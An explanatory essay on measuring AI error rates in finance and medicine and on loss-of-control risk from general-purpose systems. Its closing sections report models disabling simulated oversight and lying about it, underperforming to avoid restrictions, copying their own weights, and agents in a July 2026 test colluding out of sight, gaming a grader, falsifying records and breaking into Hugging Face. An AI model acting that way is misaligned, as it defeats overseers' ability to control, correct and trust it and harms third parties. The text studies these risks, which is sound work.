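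A lending model can show bias in its reasons for refusing applicants even when its refusal rates are similar across groups. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested four small language models on real mortgage applications, changing only whether the property was in a mostly White or a minority neighbourhood. One of them, Mistral-7B, refused the two versions at nearly the same rate, but when it refused both, it listed more reasons for the minority version. In these cases in New York, it listed an average of 3.47 reasons when the neighbourhood was Hispanic and 2.56 when it was mostly White. An audit of approval rates alone would have missed this difference. The finding may not apply to purpose-built credit scores, where the number of reasons listed is usually not left to the model.

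### Fraud detection

A fraud filter scores each payment and blocks those above a threshold. Suppose a bank handles a million card payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Each missed fraud costs $200, and each genuine payment that the filter blocks costs $5 in staff time and lost custom. (All these figures are invented.)

| Threshold (out of 100) | Frauds blocked | Frauds missed | Genuine payments blocked | Share of blocks that are correct | Total cost |
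|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 50% | $102,500 |
| 70 | 800 | 200 | 5,000 | 14% | $65,000 |
| 50 | 900 | 100 | 20,000 | 4% | $120,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 stops another 100 frauds but blocks another 15,000 genuine payments, or 150 for each extra fraud stopped. Because fraud is rare, most alarms can be false even when specificity is high, as in screening for a rare disease. At 50, the filter wrongly blocks only 2% of genuine payments, yet 96% of the payments it blocks are genuine.

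The best threshold depends on the cost of a false alarm. If customers can approve a blocked payment by text and the cost falls to $1, the lowest threshold is cheapest, at $40,000. If blocked customers leave for another bank and the cost rises to $20, the highest threshold is cheapest, at $110,000. A bank can therefore reduce the harm from its fraud filter and catch more fraud by making false alarms easier to undo, without improving the model.

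Banks also find out about most of these errors within days or weeks. Customers can confirm that a blocked payment was genuine, and they usually notice a thief's charges on their card. But thieves change their methods once a filter starts stopping them. This is a form of drift, and it means last year's error rates may be a poor guide to this year's.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that ran for 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

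Knight's order router, SMARS, took in customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges to fill them. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

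In late July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no rule requiring it.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should have.

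From 212 customer orders, the router produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff could see a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the router. Its main risk monitor gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and Power Peg started on those as well.

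By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them. Since July 2011, an SEC rule had required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under that rule.

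According to the order, a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the incident. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US markets were already nervous about economic news from Europe when one firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010). Chilton was a member of the US futures regulator, which investigated that day's crash with the SEC. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the firm used a program that set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished within 20 minutes.

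A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's trading volume can worsen a panic. If 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, it sells 9,000 in the next. If frightened traders double the volume, it sells 18,000, even though heavy trading in a falling market often means that buyers are disappearing. In the 2010 flash crash, the disruption spread to other markets within minutes. Many traders withdrew, and some securities traded at absurd prices, according to Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*, an outline of the official findings.

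Both programs followed fixed rules written by people and were not learned models, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often AI trading models make mistakes. They do show how little time there is to catch a mistake. Noticing a fault within three days would be excellent for a tool that reads mammograms, but 45 minutes was far too slow at Knight, whose router made almost 1,500 trades a second and lost about $10 million a minute. A tool that made 1,000 decisions a day would need 11 years to make 4 million, which is about how many trades the router made in those 45 minutes.

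A learned model connected to the same router could trade just as fast. Its errors would probably be harder to diagnose, because there might be no forgotten code for the engineers to find.

### When many firms share a model

Unlike Knight's fault, which began inside one company, a common-mode failure would start in many companies at once. It can turn modest individual errors into something much worse.

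Lenders that use the same model can wrongly refuse the same borrowers. Suppose each of three lenders wrongly refuses 10% of good borrowers. If their errors are independent, a good borrower has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being refused by all three. If all three use the same model, the chance is 1 in 10. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so none of them would see the difference in its own figures. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned in April 2025 that shared weaknesses in models could leave some households or businesses without services.

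In trading, independent errors tend to cancel out, as some firms buy too much while others sell too much. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express this with a standard formula. If N traders each make errors with variance σ², and ρ is the average correlation between any two traders' errors, then:

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

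Only the first part shrinks as more traders join. With 100 traders and no correlation, the variance is 1% of a single trader's. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 50.5%, and adding another million traders would lower it only to 50%.

Ross and colleagues tested this by giving seven general-purpose language models 64 market scenarios. They compared the part of each model's trading that was not explained by the gap between price and true value. This part was more alike in more capable models, and the component they shared came to roughly half of a single model's variance. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to how alike they were. Seven models are thin evidence, but if the result holds, a bank can't protect itself much by choosing a different supplier from its rivals.

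They then let models trade in a simulated market. When the information was accurate, more AI traders brought prices closer to true value. In another version, every trader received eight comments each round claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured obedience. The weakness is still realistic, since real trading programs may well read the same false news story. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues more generally that a market can work well with foolish traders as long as their mistakes are independent.

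Regulators take the possibility seriously. But in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, found little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations affect markets. This is only mildly reassuring, because few of the authorities it surveyed collect data on the problem, and no direct measure exists. One suggestion is to count how many institutions use each widely used model. If Ross and colleagues are right that different models also err together, this count would miss part of the risk. The board does cite one early sign of dependence on AI, a working paper that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume and price swings.

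The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports little evidence that financial firms use advanced AI, such as generative models and agents, for core lending or trading decisions. Firms judged these systems too unpredictable to be worth the risk. The committee expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly. In June, committee member Sarah Breeden said in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. She warned that AI agents could amplify volatility if they respond in the same way to the same triggers. The Bank is now studying this in BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), in which language models manage portfolios in a simulated market.

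### Programs that learn to collude

Trading programs can also harm a market even when each does what its owner wants. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which several programs have private information about an asset's value. A program that trades heavily on its information moves the price, which reveals the information. If all the programs trade lightly, they make more money in total, at other investors' expense, but each could gain in the short run by trading heavily.

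The programs were narrow tools that used Q-learning, a simple kind of trial-and-error learning. Each program kept a table of how well different trades had paid in different situations, and it usually picked the trade with the best record but sometimes tried one at random. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. They still earned higher profits than competition would allow, and they did so in two ways.

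When prices clearly reflected what the programs had done, the programs learned to trade lightly until the price moved sharply, and then all traded heavily for a while. This made it unprofitable for any one program to start trading heavily on its own. When prices were too noisy for that, the programs still traded lightly because of a flaw in how they learned. A program that lost money on a heavy trade through bad luck gave that trade a low score and stopped trying it, so the score was never corrected. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

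Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which the Wharton paper rules out. This is a reasonable complaint about the word, but the other investors lose money whatever the behaviour is called. The lack of an agreement matters more in law because, as Dou and colleagues point out, antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent, and here there is neither.

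A bigger doubt is whether such collusion would happen in a real market. Most studies involve two firms with identical algorithms, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). Theory and laboratory experiments suggest that collusion gets harder as more firms join. The type of algorithm also matters. In a pricing game in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026), programs that learn to avoid actions with a poor average record settled on competitive prices. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), one learning program took most of the business from another and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, which benefits customers.

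Collusion of this kind is therefore possible but far from inevitable. It would not show up in an error rate, because none of the programs' trades is wrong in the way that a biopsy can prove a mammogram reading wrong.

### What a refund can repair

Individual errors are usually easier to correct in finance than in medicine. A bank can release a blocked payment or refund a stolen one, and a lender can repay a borrower it overcharged, but a hospital can't give a patient back the time lost to a missed cancer. Some financial errors are also hard to reverse, such as a wrongly refused mortgage that stops a family from buying a house, and the family will probably never learn that the refusal was a mistake.

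In financial markets, one firm's errors can cause errors elsewhere, because every bad trade moves the price that other programs use to decide what to do. In mammography, by contrast, a false alarm about one woman does not make the program more likely to misread the next scan. Exchanges can halt trading and cancel some trades, but Knight still had to absorb a loss that left it short of capital, and its parent company merged with another firm, GETCO, within a year. Knight's orders had also distorted the prices at which other investors traded, giving some a better price and others a worse one. Fully compensating the losers from the winners' gains would have meant taking money from people who had done nothing wrong.

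## Can the error rate of a general-purpose model be known?

A general-purpose model has no single error rate, because the rate depends on what people ask it to do and on what counts as a wrong answer. Researchers can measure how often a model fails at one defined job. For example, a Microsoft system that runs on such models missed the diagnosis in 17% of a set of very hard medical cases, while doctors missed it in 64%. The 17% figure applies only to that job. Even thousands of tests without a failure can't show that a dangerous failure is very rare.

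### What counts as correct

The developers of a narrow tool define a right answer before they build it, but Relins and Birks argue that open-ended text has no such standard. A model's summary of a witness statement could mislead an officer by leaving out that the street was dark, even if every sentence in it were true. Testers could easily count false sentences, but to count harmful omissions they would have to agree on which details matter, and that depends on who reads the summary and why.

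Even automated tests of a program may miss errors. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein in which code that passed such tests was often still unfit for use.

Bias is also harder to measure. With a narrow lending tool, an auditor can compare error rates or profits between groups of borrowers. In free text, bias may lie in word choice, for instance if a model calls people of one ethnicity "aggressive" and people of another "distressed" for the same behaviour. An auditor would have to read many outputs closely to find that pattern. Relins and Birks also cite Bai and colleagues (2025), who found that models that passed direct tests for prejudice still associated race with crime and weapons in indirect tests.

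Engineers can find out what drives a narrow tool's score by changing its inputs one at a time. A general-purpose model will write a reason for almost any answer, but Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that these reasons often leave out what determined the answer. An officer who reads a well-argued risk assessment therefore can't tell whether the argument played any part in producing the result.

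It is harder to hold anyone accountable when police use a general-purpose model than when they use a narrow tool. An officer who gets a risk score from a narrow tool can weigh it against facts the tool didn't have and then take responsibility for the decision. But if a general-purpose model writes the whole analysis, the officer can find its mistakes only by redoing the work, so the model saves no time. Relins and Birks conclude that police forces can't have both the full time savings and real oversight.

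They are probably right about long analyses, but checking is often much quicker than writing. An officer can compare a quotation with the original statement in seconds. Some evidence from medicine also suggests that review works. In a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model from Google, 6.5% of its responses contained hallucinations (invented details) that cardiologists considered clinically significant. According to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, the cardiologists usually spotted them, and their assessments had fewer errors overall when they worked with the model. However, these reviewers were experts in the subject, and a busy police officer may not be.

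Relins and Birks recommend pausing operational use of general-purpose models in policing until researchers have developed ways to test them on particular police tasks and have enough results to describe how they behave there. An independent body would decide when the evidence was sufficient and could suspend a tool afterwards. They want the testing done first because a force will find it hard to give up a tool that it has already paid for and its staff depend on.

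The pause would include uses that look harmless. An incident summary may start as a convenience and become the only thing a supervisor reads before deciding whether a child needs protection. This is a good reason to distrust labels such as "low-stakes". A drawback of the pause is that officers would keep spending hours on paperwork that a model might do adequately.

Relins and Birks write that "accuracy cannot be quantified over unbounded outputs", yet they call the evidence needed to end the pause "a concrete and achievable standard". Both statements can be true if the evidence comes from testing a model on one police task at a time. Their case for a pause therefore depends on nobody having done this testing yet, not on it being impossible.

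### How much a clean record can prove

Suppose testers do agree on what counts as a failure, and a model gets through every test without one. If it fails with probability p each time, and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests with no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

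p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 tests with no failures, a model's failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. After 3,000, it could be as high as 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures, or about 4.7 million if one test fails.

An error limit of one in a million is reasonable because these products have so many users. US physicians send more than a million clinical questions a day to OpenEvidence, an AI service. If one answer in 1,000 were dangerous, they would receive more than 1,000 dangerous answers a day.

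Someone also has to grade the model's answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), physicians took a median of 127 seconds to compare a pair of AI answers. At that pace, three million judgements would take one doctor about 59 years of full-time work.

AI judges would be much cheaper than physicians, but Feng and colleagues found that they weren't a reliable substitute. They gave three leading models the same pairs of answers. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings correlated slightly negatively with the physicians' rankings. Even when the three models' judgements were pooled, the average correlation was still about zero.

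The 3/n bound applies to narrow tools too. A tool that reads mammograms would need three million tests without a failure to show that its failure rate is below one in a million. Narrow tools and general-purpose models differ in how easily a tester can find tests that represent their future work.

### Why a representative test is hard to build

A bound on a system's error rate holds only if the test cases resemble the cases the system will be used on. For a mammogram reader, a tester can take a random sample of last year's patients, because next year's will be similar. Nobody has a list of the tasks people will give a general-purpose model next year, because anyone can add a new one by writing a prompt.

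A change in the mix of questions can alter the error rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of common questions and 30% of unusual ones. If unusual questions make up 1% of the test, the measured error rate is 1.3%. If they make up 10% of real use, the actual rate is 3.9%, three times as high.

A model's answers can also depend on who is asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) put mental-health cases to 41 models and varied whether the question came from a patient, a caregiver or a clinician. The models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers, but in 66% of answers to clinicians. That may be sensible, since a clinician is a professional. But a tester who used only patients' questions would have learned little about the answers clinicians would get, and a patient who claimed to be a doctor might well get the clinician's answer.

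Small differences in wording can also affect a model's answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which two people sent a chatbot very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A test that contained only the message from the person sent to emergency care would have recorded a success.

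A general-purpose model that solves hard problems may still fail at easy ones, so testers can't generalise from its successes as they often can with people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the models' abilities as "jagged", because leading systems answer expert-level science questions but still struggle with tasks such as counting the objects in a picture. The report also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model's behaviour in a test may not match its behaviour in use.

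### Microsoft's diagnostic system

The best evidence that general-purpose models can be accurate in a high-stakes field comes from a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. The system, MAI-DxO, uses software called an orchestrator to make language models act as a panel of doctors. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes how the panel decides what to ask about the patient's history, orders tests based on the answers, and revises its list of possible diagnoses as results come in. Most earlier medical models received all the information at once.

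The patients were simulated. Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe the process on the test's website, *SDBench*. The system being tested starts with a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis, and can then ask questions or order medical tests. A second program, the gatekeeper, answers from the full case report and makes up a realistic result if the report doesn't contain one. When the system commits to a diagnosis, a judge program compares it with the true one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

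The very hard cases were 304 puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The others were more typical cases from emergency departments. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these results:

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

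With about 300 cases, chance alone could move the 83% by around four percentage points either way, far less than the 47-point gap. A version of the system designed to save money scored 81% on the hard cases.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that narrow tools are always more accurate. An AI tool that only reads mammograms could not attempt these cases. The results also show that testers can measure a general-purpose model's accuracy if they limit it to one task with an agreed answer, in this case the final diagnosis.

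The doctors did better on the typical cases than on the very hard ones, but MAI-DxO did slightly worse on the typical cases. The difference may be due to chance, or to hospital records that leave the true diagnosis less certain. It may also be because the cases that are hard for doctors are not the ones that are hard for the model.

The study has important limits. The doctors worked alone, although a hospital would normally send such puzzling cases to specialists. Every journal case has a disease to find, so the score doesn't measure how often the system would diagnose something in a healthy person. It also doesn't measure whether patients would be better off. Peter Brodeur worked on an earlier study in which OpenAI's o1 model did better than two physicians on 76 emergency cases. He warned that a model can name the right disease and still recommend unnecessary tests that harm the patient,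 according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*.

### What happens when the public asks

Chatbots do much worse when they have to get their information from an ordinary person. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name possible conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three chatbots, while others used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

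| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model named a relevant condition when it had the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model chose the right course of action when it had the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. Most people in both groups chose the wrong next step, at about the same rate.

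Accuracy fell in two stages. First, participants often did not tell the models about important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only part of the necessary information. Participants then failed to pick out the good suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and gave people little help in choosing between them.

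Exam-style tests did not predict these results. On some scenarios, models scored above 80% on multiple-choice questions about the same conditions, while the people using them scored below 20%. The FDA's idea of assessing generative AI as clinicians are assessed could therefore mislead if that mostly means exams. Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients scored better than real people, and their results were only weakly related to those of real people.

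That last result is a reason to be careful with MAI-DxO's scores, because the gatekeeper answers every question from a well-written case report. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to the system. Newer chatbots than the three in the UK experiment may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but only another trial with real people can show whether they are.

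Some answers are dangerous even when the question is clear. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians judged 888 answers from four chatbots to 222 questions. They rated 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, and 13% of those from GPT-4o and Llama 3. Even at 5%, a person who asked 20 such questions would have a 64% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer, if errors were independent. The physicians were looking for faults, so the rate in everyday use may be lower.

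### Are specialised medical models more accurate?

If generality caused errors, models that specialise in medicine should make fewer errors than general-purpose models, but the evidence is mixed. The specialised models in these studies still answer almost any medical question in free text, so they are not narrow AI tools like a mammogram reader.

Feng and colleagues found that OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool, clearly outperformed general-purpose models. They asked 149 physicians to compare the systems' answers to 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence, without telling them which system had written each answer. For each system, they subtracted the percentage of comparisons it lost from the percentage it won. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored about −2, and GPT-5.5 scored −21.

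OpenEvidence had some advantages in this test. The questions came from its own users, the company sent out the surveys, and about half of the physicians had accounts with it. Its lead was smaller among physicians without accounts, and smaller still (14 points on accuracy) on questions from an independent set. Answer length also seems to have influenced the physicians. Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons.

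Other comparisons favour general-purpose models or find little difference:

- *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models and found that general-purpose ones consistently beat specialised ones. GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, while MedGemma, a much smaller medical model, scored 5.9%.
- In *HIVMedQA* (2025), which used questions about HIV care, extra medical training did not put models ahead of general-purpose ones, although MedGemma often came second.
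- *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tested how well models could criticise biomedical papers, and found similar scores for several specialised models and the general ones they came from.

The most likely explanation is that "specialised" means different things. Most of the medical models in these three comparisons are small general models with extra training on medical text, tested against far larger ones. OpenEvidence is a finished product that its developers have tuned for doctors' questions. Feng and colleagues attribute its lead to engineering, and don't conclude that general-purpose models are unable to do the job.

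None of these scores is an error rate, because the result of a comparison doesn't show whether either answer is correct or safe. The physicians also often disagreed. Two who saw the same pair of answers gave matching ratings only about three-quarters of the time, and much of that agreement could have come from chance. This supports Relins and Birks, since even specialists in the relevant field had no settled standard for a good answer.

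### Fewer errors that are harder to predict

A general-purpose model could make fewer mistakes than a narrow tool and still be the riskier choice, because staff can guard against mistakes only if they have some idea where to look. Suppose a narrow tool makes 300 errors in 10,000 scans, and 250 of them are on the 500 scans that are blurred. A general-purpose model makes only 200 errors, but they are spread evenly. Staff have time to recheck 500 scans, and they correct every error they see. (These figures are invented.)

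| | Narrow tool | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before checking | 300 | 200 |
| Errors among the 500 rechecked scans | 250 | 10 |
| Errors that remain | 50 | 190 |

The narrow tool starts with 50% more errors and ends with about a quarter as many. The advantage disappears if nobody knows that blurred scans are the problem.

Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, make a stronger claim for specialisation. They conjecture that, for a fixed amount of computing power, a model has to give up reliability to gain breadth. Their example is a tiny language model that only analyses how beams bend under load. All its outputs had a valid structure, but some of its numbers may still have been wrong. The medical comparisons give the conjecture little support, though the models compared did not have equal computing power.

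Narrow tools can also fail in places nobody expected. Epic's first sepsis model had only one task, yet its accuracy ranged from good at some hospitals to worse than guessing at others. With a narrow tool, however, investigators know what to measure at each new site. A hospital can check a sepsis alert by counting alerts and sepsis cases, but a hospital that gives its staff an open chatbot would first have to find out what they use it for.

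### Measuring one use at a time

A general-purpose model is much easier to measure when an organisation limits it to one task, with a known group of users and an agreed definition of failure. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where 103 clinical officers worked with or without help from a language model. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjusting for other differences, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so there may have been no benefit.

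Relins and Birks say policing lacks this kind of evidence. It describes the care patients received rather than the accuracy of each piece of advice, but the care probably matters more to a clinic manager.

The researchers did not attribute any serious adverse event among the trial's 4,693 patients to the model. By the 3/n bound, this rules out a rate above roughly 1 in 1,600, if the patients were typical and their outcomes independent. A clinic network that treated a million patients a year could still have more than 600 serious events caused by the model without contradicting the trial.

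Relins and Birks point out that updates are a problem even when a model is used for only one task. A developer can change a model's behaviour by retraining it, so approval of one version is weak evidence about the next. An organisation with a single use can at least run its old cases through the new version and compare the answers, but this doesn't show how staff and patients would have responded to the new answers.

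## What could a highly capable general system do that a narrow tool cannot?

A highly capable general system could pursue a goal nobody intended and get around the people trying to stop it. A narrow tool such as a mammogram reader can do a lot of harm by being wrong, but it has no way to resist correction. Nobody has observed a loss of control so far. The closest real event came in July 2026, when about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on another company's servers.

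### The argument for loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. People could also lose control gradually, by relying on AI for more and more decisions, but the argument here is about systems that actively undermine control.

Suppose a health service tells a highly capable general system to shorten its waiting list. The example is hypothetical, and so is the system. The argument has four steps:

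1. The system has broad knowledge and can pursue its goal in many settings. It can rearrange operating schedules, negotiate with suppliers, write software and edit records.
2. Its goal is not quite what people meant. The health service wants to treat patients sooner, but deleting patients from the list also makes the list shorter.
3. Some things help with nearly every goal, including access to accounts and data, money, computing power and freedom from interruption. The system needs no fear of death for this. It only has to work out that the list will stop shrinking if staff switch it off.
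4. It understands its overseers well enough to act on that knowledge. If it can predict that staff will intervene when they find the deletions, hiding them helps to keep the list short.

If a general system tries to avoid being shut down and is capable enough to succeed, staff may be unable to correct it. Avoiding shutdown would help a system achieve almost any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, and it is the most important step in the argument because it applies so widely. However, it doesn't show that a system would actually resist shutdown. An employee with a deadline might get more done by locking the boss out of the building, but hardly anyone does. Training may give AI systems similarly strong habits of accepting correction, though experts disagree about how reliably developers can instil them.

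A mammogram reader can't do most of this, and a trading program can do very little of it:

| | Mammogram reader | Trading program |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue a goal in many settings | No: it turns an image into a score | No: it can only place orders |
| Gain access and resources | No: a score can't obtain anything | Only money, within its own account |
| Avoid interruption | No: it has no plan that a shutdown could interrupt | Perhaps crudely, if trial and error taught it to avoid trades that trigger a halt |
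| Act on knowledge of its overseers | No: it has learned about images, not staff | No, beyond patterns in prices |

Making the mammogram reader more accurate wouldn't change its column, because it would gain no new actions and no information about people. Someone could still use a narrow tool for a catastrophic purpose, such as designing a pathogen, but the person, rather than the tool, would be pursuing the goal. Only the second step, in which a system learns a goal slightly different from the intended one, can occur in a narrow tool.

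### Errors and misdirected successes

A system can make an error by failing at the intended task, or achieve a misdirected success by completing a task that nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It still navigated well, but it had learned to reach that location instead of the coin.

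Epic's first sepsis alert had a similar problem. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that one of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The model could therefore score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

When a system pursues the wrong goal successfully, its error rate may not reveal the problem, because the system does well on whatever the testers measure. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a boat-racing program that kept circling one area, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race. Anyone who looked only at its score would have thought it raced very well.

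More skill usually reduces errors, but it can do more harm when a system is pursuing the wrong goal. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that the answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. Early evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit mistakes in the feedback they receive.

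The damage a system can cause depends on the range of actions it can take. The racing program could only drive in circles, and the sepsis model could only send unhelpful alerts. An agent that can write software and use the internet can seek a high score in ways its developers never considered.

### What models have done in staged tests

Researchers have observed some of the behavior this argument describes in laboratory tests, according to Bengio and colleagues. When testers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Some models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. In another study, researchers presented files to a model as its own code and parameters, and the model copied them to a new server.

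Existing models produced these outputs, but the situations were artificial, and telling a model to succeed at all costs encourages ruthless behavior. The models also tended to fail in basic ways or get caught. They couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, which a system would probably need to keep copies of itself running.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, was not staged. The most detailed account of how the agents behaved is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that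 the agents had sent each other.

OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use one particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are, by accident, impossible to break into in the intended way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but on 8 July an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents eventually used the store as a message board.

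Within hours, the agents worked out how the test generated its correct answers. They could have submitted those answers and passed. But they had read the paper describing the test and wrongly expected a grader to check how they had obtained each answer, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate.

On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet. The next day hundreds of agents joined an attack on the company, mostly hoping to learn how the grader worked. By early on 12 July they had reached private databases and code. Many of the agents then stopped at the same moment, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

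The agents' real behaviour here matched much of the loss-of-control argument. They started with a narrow assignment and ended up attacking a company unrelated to it. They also sought resources that might be useful later. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found that 66 showed a general interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or logins.

The agents did not behave as if their own survival mattered most. Some deliberately risked crashing or ending their own runs to gather information for the others, and agents that were running out of time passed on their notes. These actions kept the shared project going.

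The agents also tried to act on what they knew about their overseers, but not very well. They falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts, all in small and obvious tests. They aimed these at the automated grader, which they had misunderstood, and rarely wrote about deceiving people.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to e-mail a researcher from a hacked account. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so.

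METR's evidence has important gaps. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, agreed on the questions with METR, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the reading, and they caught it making mistakes. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, so released models might behave differently. However, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more similar incidents across all the major AI companies.

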